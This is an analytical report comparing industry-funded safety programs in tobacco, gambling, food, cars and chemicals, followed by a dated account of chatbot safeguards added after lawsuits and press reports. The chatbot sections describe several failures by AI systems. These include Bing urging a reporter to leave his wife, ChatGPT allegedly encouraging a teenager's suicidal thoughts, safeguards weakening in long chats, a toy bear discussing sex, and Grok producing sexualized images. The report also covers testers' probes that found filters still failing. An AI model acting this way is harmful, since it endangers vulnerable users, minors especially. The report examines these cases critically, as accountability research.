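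These documents are good evidence of the companies' motives, but a program run for cynical reasons can still discourage some teenagers from smoking. Researchers had to study teenagers to find out whether the programs had this effect.

Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company*, used commercial ratings data from 75 American media markets to estimate how often young people in each market saw tobacco companies' antismoking advertisements. They combined these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, the analysis controlled for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other antismoking advertising, and public agencies and a health foundation paid for the work.

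Advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to whether students smoked or what they thought about smoking. Advertisements urging parents to talk to their children were associated with more smoking among students in grades 10 and 12, who are mostly 15 to 18. Each additional viewing in the four months before the survey was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month, equivalent, for example, to a smoking rate of about 22% instead of 20%. Students in these grades who saw more of these advertisements also thought smoking was less harmful and were more likely to intend to smoke.

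That difference is surprisingly large for one television advertisement, which is a reason for caution. The study used average exposure in each market and had no record of what individual students watched. Companies may also have bought more airtime where teenage smoking was already a problem, or something else may have changed in those places. So the finding of harm is suggestive at best. The lack of any visible benefit from the youth advertisements is harder to dismiss, because a program that worked well should have had some detectable effect among 100,000 students.

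Philip Morris's youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", ran from 1998 to 2002 and featured wholesome teenagers explaining why they didn't smoke. A rival campaign, "truth", began in 2000 with ads about how cigarette companies had marketed to teenagers and hidden the dangers of smoking. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, compared the two by following students in seven communities over three annual surveys.

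Students who remembered seeing "truth" many times had 25% lower odds of starting to smoke than students who hardly remembered it. Remembering "Think. Don't Smoke" made no difference to whether students started. Students who remembered seeing it many times had 76% higher odds of developing an intention to smoke soon, though they did not differ on the study's four other measures of intention. The campaign seems to have persuaded mainly students at low risk of smoking. It was associated with somewhat stronger antismoking views among them, but had almost no such association among students at high risk.

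The comparison has serious weaknesses. Teenagers who dislike smoking may remember antismoking advertisements better, which alone could make a campaign look effective. Only 47% of the original 34,740 students completed all three surveys. One of the researchers worked for the American Legacy Foundation, which ran "truth". The project began as an experiment that randomly assigned some communities to receive extra "truth" advertising. Smoking and awareness of the campaign barely differed between the two groups, so the researchers relied instead on what students remembered.

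Other evidence on the "truth" campaign is mixed too. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, a later study, found no association between seeing the advertisements and smoking among young adults one or two years later. Its possible explanations include that the effect fades and that advertisements for teenagers don't work on 20-year-olds.

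Cigarette companies also paid for "truth". Their 1998 legal settlement with the American states created the foundation and required them to fund it. Unlike in their own programs, the companies could not choose what the advertisements said. One company, Lorillard, went to court to stop the advertisements, arguing that they violated the settlement's ban on vilifying the industry. It lost in 2006.

"The Real Cost", a later campaign by the FDA, is also funded by fees that federal law makes tobacco companies pay. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed a national sample of 5,185 young people. Those who saw the advertisements frequently had about 30% lower odds of starting to smoke than those who saw few or none. Some of the researchers worked for the FDA, and exposure to the advertisements was not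 randomly assigned. Still, the two campaigns that the industry paid for but did not control produced more encouraging results than the one it controlled.

A weak program can also do harm that surveys of teenagers can't detect, even if it has no effect on the people who watch it. *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a history of Philip Morris's later work on helping smokers quit, notes that the tobacco companies' youth programs drew money away from prevention that worked and gave them a defence in court.

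### Gambling

In 2014 four of Britain's largest gambling companies set up the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling advertising. Its main work was a campaign launched in 2015 with the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop". According to *When the Fun Stops, Stop* (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021), a study of the campaign's origins and evidence, about 40% of British gambling companies displayed the slogan by 2018. An advertising agency wrote the slogan, and the original design printed "FUN" in much larger letters than the final "STOP". The group adjusted the sizes in June 2015, but "FUN" was still larger.

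The Senet Group hired a market research company to survey about 2,000 adults at a time, and then claimed that the campaign had led millions of gamblers to change their behaviour. The company asked people whether they knew the slogan and whether it had prompted them to gamble more responsibly, but did not objectively measure their betting. In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, rejected the claim that the campaign reduced harm. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues found nothing in the surveys to support that claim, and report that the Senet Group continued to claim success.

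Independent researchers then tested the slogan by giving gamblers real money to bet. In one set of experiments, people who saw the yellow version bet no less than people who saw no message, and in some comparisons they bet a larger share of their money. The final published work found no credible protective effect on football bets or online roulette.

In October 2021 the industry replaced the slogan with "take time to think". In *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues recruited 2,305 British online gamblers and gave nearly all of them £5 to keep or bet on a working roulette game. They randomly assigned the gamblers to see no message, to see the message throughout, or to see it throughout and also have to close a pop-up carrying it before playing. Neither way of showing the message changed how much the gamblers bet, how fast they played,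 how many spins they made or whether they asked for information about help.

An online game with £5 is very different from a night of chasing losses. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. The researchers calculated that groups of 500 would have a 79% chance of revealing a difference of six percentage points in the share of money bet, and the actual groups had more than 700 people each. A change of one or two points would probably have gone unnoticed, though it might be worthwhile across millions of gamblers. But the industry had no evidence of even that small an effect when it adopted the message.

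Some gambling companies also pay for television advertisements about deposit limits and other protective tools. In *Not always as advertised*, by Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2,741 gamblers rated their urge to gamble before and after watching a 30-second advertisement. The companies' safer-gambling advertisements increased the urge compared with advertisements for products like instant coffee, as did their ordinary advertisements offering free bets. Both types of gambling company advertisement carried the same brands and colours. Advertisements in which people described how gambling had harmed them reduced the urge. These came from GambleAware, a charity that then depended on voluntary donations from gambling companies. Britain has since replaced those donations with a compulsory levy. The experiment measured urges immediately after viewing rather than actual betting, but it suggests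 that a company's own branding can undercut its warning.

GambleAware's earlier "Bet Regret" campaign, which used wrestlers and jokes, did not change the urge to gamble. The University of Bristol puts the campaign's 2019 budget at £3.3 million, compared with the more than £1.5 billion a year that the industry spent on advertising.

Safety messages written by outsiders are not necessarily better than those written by companies. *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025), funded by settlements between gambling companies and their regulator, tested messages that a behavioural research consultancy had written to make protective tools seem normal. The trial randomly assigned 4,532 people who gamble to see one of three messages or none on a mock gambling site. Among those who saw the new messages, 24.5% said they were likely to take some protective action in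 the next three months, compared with 21.1% of those who saw none. But the new messages did not do significantly better than one adapted from a real gambling company's website, which explained what help was available. The consultancy treats these stated intentions as an upper limit on what people would do.

### Pop-up messages

The most favourable gambling study, *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015), compared customers' behaviour in 800,000 sessions before an online gambling company changed a pop-up message and 800,000 sessions after. The pop-up appeared when someone had played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. In September 2013 the company replaced a plain notice with a longer one, which added that few people play so long, that the chance of winning does not improve with time, and that a break often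 helps.

| | Plain message | Longer message |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that reached 1,000 games | 11,232 | 11,878 |
| Sessions that ended at the message | 75 | 169 |
| Share that ended | 0.67% | About 1.4% |

At the old rate, about 80 of the later sessions would have ended at the message, so the new wording seems to have ended roughly 90 more. More than 98% of players carried on. The company did not randomly choose who saw which message, but the number of sessions ending at exactly 1,000 games was well above the numbers ending just before or after, and it is hard to think of another cause. It is less clear whether the players who stopped stayed away, because they could log in again a minute later, and most of them played on past the message on another occasion.

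Auer worked for Neccton, a company that sells player-protection software to gambling businesses. The gambling company supplied the data, and the two researchers had written the new message themselves. They declared no commercial or financial relationship that could be a conflict of interest. Their numbers are modest, so there is little reason to think they inflated them. Their ties matter more when judging their conclusion that pop-ups are worthwhile as part of a larger set of tools, because Neccton sold such tools.

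Other evidence on pop-ups is less consistent. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, reports mixed results from nine studies of generic pop-up messages, some in laboratories and some in real venues. In one study, players who received warnings while winning made fewer spins, but warnings did not slow players who were losing, presumably the ones who most need to stop.

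### Alcohol and food

In 2012, under a voluntary agreement with the government, British alcohol companies pledged to remove one billion units of alcohol from the market by the end of 2015, mainly by selling weaker drinks. A unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol, and a billion units was about 2% of the alcohol Britons bought. The Department of Health announced in 2014 that the industry had already beaten the target.

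John Holmes, Colin Angus and Petra Meier, researchers at the University of Sheffield, argued in the BMJ in 2015 that the government's figures were too sensitive to its assumptions, and that it could not separate the pledge's effect from ordinary changes in what people drink. Britain had also changed its beer taxes in October 2011 to favour weak beer, so some of the shift might have happened without the pledge. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues cite an Australian experiment in which public-health agencies' advertisements did more than the alcohol industry's educational ones to make drinkers want to cut down. The industry's advertisements led viewers to see drinkers as more fun-loving.

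American food companies went further and let outsiders check their results. In 2010, sixteen of them, including Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and General Mills, promised to sell 1.5 trillion fewer calories a year by 2015 than in 2007. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid researchers at the University of North Carolina to examine sales data. They found that the companies sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, more than four times the cut they had promised for 2015. That was about 78 fewer calories a day for each American.

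But the baseline year was three years before the pledge, and there was a recession in between. The same research group studied purchases by households with children and found that calories from these companies' products were already falling before the pledge and fell no faster afterwards than the earlier trend predicted. Meeting a target is weak evidence that a pledge changed anything if a company could have met it by carrying on as before. Without an outside evaluation, only the 6.4 trillion figure would have been public.

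### Parental controls on social media

Social media companies have mostly answered criticism about children with tools for parents, which can help only families who turn them on. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and that fewer than 10% of those teenagers' parents had changed any settings. At a Senate hearing that month, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said that about 400,000 (2%) of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States had linked their accounts to a parent's.

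Parents who use such tools are probably the ones already paying attention, so the children at greatest risk may be the least likely to have them. Low uptake could also mean that parents supervise in other ways or see no need to.

Settings that apply automatically reach far more people than settings users must turn on themselves. In September 2024 Meta began moving teenagers on Instagram into accounts with restrictions already switched on. In April 2025 it reported that, by its own count, 97% of those aged 13 to 15 had kept them. Those teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so keeping them was not entirely their choice. The figure also doesn't show whether the restrictions work. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and academic researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and reported that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta disputed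 their account.

Child-resistant caps worked imperfectly even though parents didn't have to ask for them. Parental controls that families have to find and switch on are at a much greater disadvantage, and nobody has shown that the ones on social media reduce any particular harm.

### Insurers and testing laboratories

Insurance companies have paid for some of the most successful safety work in any consumer industry. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers founded in 1959 and still fund, spent its first decade mostly supporting other people's campaigns for better driving. In 1969 it turned to research on vehicles and roads under William Haddon, who had previously run the federal road-safety agency. In 1995 it began publishing ratings of new car models based on offset crash tests, in which only part of the car's front hits a barrier.

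Carmakers redesigned their cars to score better. When the institute later compared ratings with deaths on real roads, it found that a driver in a car rated "good" in the offset test was 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car rated "poor". In the side-impact test, a "good" rating was associated with a 70% lower risk of dying in a crash on the driver's side. These studies are observational, and the institute was evaluating its own tests. People who buy highly rated cars may also drive more carefully. The institute adjusted for some differences between drivers and vehicles, and careful buyers are unlikely to account for all of a 70% gap.

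Carmakers also learned to pass the exact test. In 2012 the institute added a harder crash test, in which a small part of the car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs rated "good" on the driver's side, and only one earned that rating on both sides. The institute then began rating the passenger side too. Chatbot developers would probably also tailor their products to a fixed, published set of safety tests.

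Underwriters Laboratories, now known as UL, also began with fire insurers' money. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring for insurers at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, opened it as a testing laboratory in 1894. It wrote standards for electrical products and let those that passed carry its mark. Many local codes and workplace rules came to require listed equipment, so a maker that lost the mark could lose much of its market. Electrical fires became much rarer relative to the amount of electricity people used, but so much else changed over the century that nobody can say how many fires UL prevented.

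UL later came to depend on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests, which is an obvious weakness. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, which made circuit breakers for millions of American homes, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL listings through deception. A breaker that fails to trip can start a fire, and homeowners had no way to tell that the UL mark on theirs was unreliable.

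Insurers benefit when there are fewer crashes and fires because they pay fewer claims. This interest is weaker over the long run, since competition eventually turns lower claims into lower premiums, and the industry would shrink if there were no accidents to insure against. But an insurer never gains from a particular crash, whereas a cigarette company gains when a particular teenager starts to smoke.

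### Chemical makers and self-regulation without penalties

Chemical companies had a stronger reason than cigarette companies to want less harm, because an accident at one company's plant damages the whole industry's reputation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash, writing for the US National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

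Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes why voluntary industry codes are fragile. Some of the worst polluters may join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Members may then do less than they promised, because others can't easily see what they do. Each company would also rather leave the expense to its competitors, since the whole industry benefits from a better reputation.

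In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined about 1,500 chemical companies, accounting for the size of their plants and the products they made. Members of the Responsible Care program reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Joining cost little, and the program had no means of enforcement. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

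Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the study did not measure, such as having pollution that was harder to reduce. The study therefore can't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse, but its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the code helped. In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

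### What separates success from failure

These programs differ in four ways: whether their funders benefit when harm falls, who controls the message or the test, whether companies that do badly face consequences, and whether outsiders evaluate the results.

| Program | Payer gains if harm falls? | Who controls it | Penalty for doing badly | Outside evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think. Don't Smoke" | No | Cigarette company | None | Yes | No drop in smoking found |
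| "truth" | No | Independent foundation | Does not apply | Partly | Less smoking among teenagers who remembered it |
| "When the Fun Stops, Stop" | Mostly no | Gambling companies | None | Yes | No reduction in betting found |
| Food companies' calorie pledge | Mostly no | Food companies | None | Yes | Target met, effect of pledge unclear |
| Responsible Care | Partly | Trade association | None at first | Yes | Members improved more slowly |
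| Insurers' crash tests | Yes | Insurers' institute | Bad publicity, lost sales | Mostly its own | Fewer deaths in better-rated cars |

The companies' financial interest explains much of this. A youth campaign that worked would leave a cigarette company with fewer future customers. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that British gambling companies made 60% of their profits from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so, so an effective warning would reduce profits for the companies displaying it. Companies have been much more helpful where safety doesn't reduce sales, as drug makers were with tamper-evident packaging after the Tylenol murders.

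However, a funder's interest in preventing harm isn't enough to make a safety program work. Car insurers had the same reason to prevent crashes in 1960 as in 1995, but they got much better results from testing cars than from urging people to drive safely.

Taking control of a safety program away from the company that funds it can partly make up for the company's conflict of interest. The "truth" and "The Real Cost" campaigns both used tobacco companies' money to spread messages that the companies would not have spread themselves. In the settlement-funded gambling trial, however, the independent message did about as well as a plain, informative one from the industry. Independence seems to matter most when the company would rather people didn't hear the truthful message.

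Penalties can also come from outside government. A poor crash rating embarrasses a carmaker and reduces its sales, and losing the UL mark can keep a product out of buildings. Responsible Care offered its members a good reputation without threatening a comparable penalty. The same is true of most parental controls, since a platform loses little if hardly anyone uses them.

Outside evaluation makes failure visible sooner, though it doesn't protect anyone by itself. The gambling industry used its first slogan for about six years, relying on surveys it had commissioned. The insurers' institute is an exception. It has mostly evaluated itself, and could do so credibly because anyone can check its work against a public database of deaths on American roads. Chatbot companies keep most of the equivalent data private.

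These conclusions are based on a handful of well-known cases, and the four features tend to occur together. A payer that wants harm to fall, for example, is also more likely to allow a tough test and an honest count. No one has varied the features one at a time, so these cases can't show which are necessary. The studies of failed programs are better at ruling out large benefits than small ones.

A chatbot company's interest in reducing harm probably depends on the harm. Referring a suicidal user to a crisis line loses the company very little business, while a death can be very expensive for it, so there is a reasonable chance that a company funding a program on crisis responses is sincere. A program to reduce emotional dependence is closer to the gambling case. A flat monthly subscription weakens the comparison somewhat, because longer conversations increase computing costs without adding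 revenue. But attached users are more likely to renew, so a companion app that taught its customers to need it less would lose subscriptions.

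## How chatbot safeguards followed deaths, lawsuits and press reports

Since 2023, chatbot companies have repeatedly announced new safeguards within days or weeks of a lawsuit, a regulator's order or a damaging news story. As with steamboats and the Elixir, this timing does not prove that outside pressure caused the changes. Companies often start building a safeguard months before they announce it, and some have announced safeguards that barely worked.

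### The first cases, in 2023

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American maker of the chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, which closed the app to them. The Garante cited press reports of tests on the app in its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). It acted because of the risk to minors and did not have to identify a child who had been harmed.

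Replika had no age checks until 2 February 2023, although Luka said it excluded minors, according to *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board. On 3 March, Luka told the regulator that it was using an age gate, a screen that asks for a date of birth. In June 2023 the regulator agreed to lift the block if Luka met several conditions, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). One condition was a waiting period before a rejected child could try another birth date, which Luka set at 24 hours. In April 2025 the Garante fined the company €5 million and found its age checks still deficient. One flaw was that users could get in with a false adult age and edit their details afterwards, as IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* notes. Luka challenged the decision in court.

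Replika also removed erotic role-play in early February 2023. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the change was unrelated to the Italian order or to investors (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). Yet when Luka asked the Garante on 31 March to lift the block, it listed its limits on sexual conversation among the measures it had taken. This is weak evidence against Kuyda's account, since any company under investigation would mention measures that helped its case.

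By then Replika had partly reversed the change. *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that people who had joined before 1 February could return to the old version. The removal had caused distress, and the OECD's database of AI incidents lists it as *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features* (2023).

Larger companies reacted to bad publicity that spring. On 16 February the New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, then began relaxing the limit within a week. In March, a Washington Post columnist posing as a 15-year-old got advice from Snapchat's chatbot on hiding the smell of alcohol. Snap announced 21 days later that the chatbot would take users' ages into account.

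Also in March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai. Chai's co-founder said that staff had hurried to add a crisis message once they heard about the death. The death was a public warning to other companies whose users might confide in a chatbot. If the industry had learned from harm as readily as Wildavsky hoped, companies would have had strong safeguards for people in crisis before the lawsuits of 2024 and 2025.

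### Character.AI and the Garcia suit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October. She alleged that the company and its founders had knowingly marketed a predatory product to children, causing his death (Common Sense Media, 2024). Character.AI declined to discuss the case but said that its characters are for entertainment and that every chat carries a reminder that they are fictional (Nolan, 2025, *AI chatbots are harming young people. Regulators are scrambling to keep up*). The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

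Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Her son had died 237 days earlier. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company linked to the measures in a public message of condolence. The measures included a pop-up with a suicide hotline. When Futurism, a technology news site, tested the pop-up, it rarely appeared, even after testers urgently declared suicidal intent, and this had hardly changed weeks later.

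Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers on 12 December 2024, the same week another family sued the company. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company said it had developed the model over the past month. The work therefore probably started after Garcia sued but before the new lawsuit, which could have affected little more than the date of the announcement.

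Character.AI spent a year adding filters before it made its largest change. In October 2025 the company said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, dates the change to 25 November 2025, 399 days after Garcia's suit and 636 days after her son's death. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users* reports that the company credited "reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts, and parents". According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, regulators had been asking about open-ended chat in general as well as about particular content.

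### OpenAI and the Raine suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, 137 days later. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) presents these allegations from the parents' side. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

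OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that any harm resulted at least partly from "misuse" of ChatGPT, and that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the family had quoted selectively from the conversations and that the court needed to know more about Adam's mental health. The two sides agree that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT but disagree about what those conversations contributed to his death.

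On the day of the suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said it had planned to share more after its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now. It also admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Nolan that this was like a car company offering seat belts it could not guarantee beyond 20 kilometres.

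A week after the suit, OpenAI described its plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said the work was already underway and that it had begun building tools for families earlier that year. OpenAI released parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent and teenager must first agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as memory. If software detects signs of self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent.

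On 27 October, 62 days after the suit, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that a model update had cut inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental-health experts had helped, but OpenAI judged the responses by its own standard. On the day of the suit, the company had also said it was exploring ways to involve a user's friends or family in a crisis. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the launch of such a feature for adults 254 days later, in May 2026.

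In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse outright any conversation about self-harm, according to Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding the chatbot to encourage or enable self-harm. In early 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off a new list of prohibited content but kept the instruction not to encourage self-harm.

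The family's lawyers call this change a deliberate choice to keep people talking. They have not yet proved that motive, and there is a reasonable argument for the change. A flat refusal may make a desperate person feel rejected, while a longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances to direct them to help. But a longer conversation also gives a fallible chatbot more chances to do harm, which is why OpenAI's admission about long conversations matters.

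### Meta, AI toys and Grok

Some companies changed their products after disclosures that involved no known death. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, including a passage that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages mistakes, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. This is the clearest link in the record between a disclosure and a change, because Meta itself named the cause.

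Fifteen days after the story, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. In January 2026, shortly before trials over its social media products, it said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

Only the leak showed outsiders how permissive Meta's rules were. Antonina Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that companies lose more trust when a problem leaks than when they disclose it themselves. She also argues that adding safety after launch costs far more and works less well than building it in. She offers no measurements, but Character.AI's year of successive fixes fits her argument.

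The fastest withdrawal was of Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. On 13 November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had discussed sexual subjects and told testers where to find dangerous household objects. By the next day its maker, FoloToy, had suspended sales, and OpenAI had cut off FoloToy's access for breaking OpenAI's rules. FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, saying it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safety systems. PIRG had not identified an injured child, so this was a case of setting standards before harm, though an outside test had forced it.

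Around the end of 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. The people harmed were mostly those pictured, not the users. Reuters reported the practice on 2 January 2026. A week later, the social network X limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced blocks on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had produced. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new limits, it still produced sexualized images in most of their attempts.

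The response came about five months after consumer groups asked American regulators, in August 2025, to investigate Grok's sexual-image features, though only twelve days after the news story.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the state lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. Users get this version if they say they are aged 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The launch also added break reminders, homework help that steers students away from ready-made answers, and alerts about eating disorders for parents with linked accounts.

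Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. On 7 October, in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk". ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary, and some protections worked less well than before. It still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person. Accounts registered as adult stayed in the adult version for days even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13.

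The most worrying result for parents was that no parent's account received an alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in some cases for up to an hour. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that the system responds to a long history and not to the seriousness of what a teenager says.

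According to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, OpenAI replied that linking two accounts can take several hours and that testers had mostly finished before linking was complete. This explanation fits the results as well as the institute's does, because the older accounts had finished linking and had also built up a history. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by linking an account, leaving it unused for a few weeks, and then starting a conversation about suicide. Until someone does this, the cause of the failure is uncertain. Under either explanation, a parent who links accounts in the evening would not get the protection they would reasonably expect that night.

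OpenAI's other answers are less convincing. It said its own, larger data showed ChatGPT displaying hotlines to more users under 18 during the period, but the chatbot could have done that and still missed a quarter of the cases in which it should have displayed one. OpenAI also said it deliberately waits for several signals of a user's age, which can take two weeks, and applies some weaker protections in the meantime. Waiting is a sensible way to avoid misclassifying adults, but it could leave a child in crisis without full protections for two weeks.

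The institute's testers were not real teenagers. OpenAI may also have updated its models between the two rounds, so the new version may not have caused every change in the results. AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. The organization had also called the 2025 parental controls "a good starting point", so it was not automatically opposed to the company.

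On 14 October, a week after the assessment, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and preys on vulnerable users, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. By then, according to Newsroom America, the company also faced dozens of private suits and an investigation by 42 states.

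OpenAI said it had built protections for teenagers that many rival products lack. It also told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. We can learn little from an average about the few who spend hours on it, who are the most likely to appear in these cases. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that every incident in the suits may have happened before ChatGPT for Teens existed, so the states' evidence may also be out of date.

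### The dated record

| Incident or disclosure | Date | Safeguard that followed | Date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order against Replika | 2 Feb 2023 | Age gate | By 3 Mar 2023 | At most 29 |
| Newspaper account of Bing's chatbot | 16 Feb 2023 | Limit on length of conversations | 17 Feb 2023 | 1 |
| Newspaper test of Snapchat's chatbot | 14 Mar 2023 | Replies adjusted for age | 4 Apr 2023 | 21 |
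| Garcia suit against Character.AI | 22 Oct 2024 | First safety update | 22 Oct 2024 | 0 |
| Garcia suit | 22 Oct 2024 | Separate model for teenagers | 12 Dec 2024 | 51 |
| Garcia suit | 22 Oct 2024 | End of open-ended chat for minors | 25 Nov 2025 | 399 |
| Report on Meta's chatbot rules | 14 Aug 2025 | New limits on chats with teenagers | 29 Aug 2025 | 15 |
| Report on Meta's chatbot rules | 14 Aug 2025 | Pause in teenagers' access to characters announced | 23 Jan 2026 | 162 |
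| Raine suit against OpenAI | 26 Aug 2025 | Parental controls | 29 Sept 2025 | 34 |
| Raine suit | 26 Aug 2025 | Trusted Contact for adults | 7 May 2026 | 254 |
| Test of the Kumma bear | 13 Nov 2025 | Sales suspended | 14 Nov 2025 | 1 |
| Report on Grok's images | 2 Jan 2026 | Limits on editing real people | 14 Jan 2026 | 12 |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | 18 Aug 2026 | 49 to 78 |

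Small changes came within about two months, while larger ones often took most of a year or more. The table shows the order of events, not their causes. For example, ChatGPT for Teens came 357 days after the Raine suit and a few weeks after Florida's, so the dates alone don't show whether either suit prompted it.

### Whether the incidents caused the safeguards

A company that constantly updates its product will nearly always announce something soon after an incident. If a company announces safety changes at random times, averaging one every 30 days, the chance that at least one falls in the 34 days after a given lawsuit is about 68%, even if the company ignores the lawsuit. The 34-day gap between the Raine suit and parental controls is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the suit prompted them.

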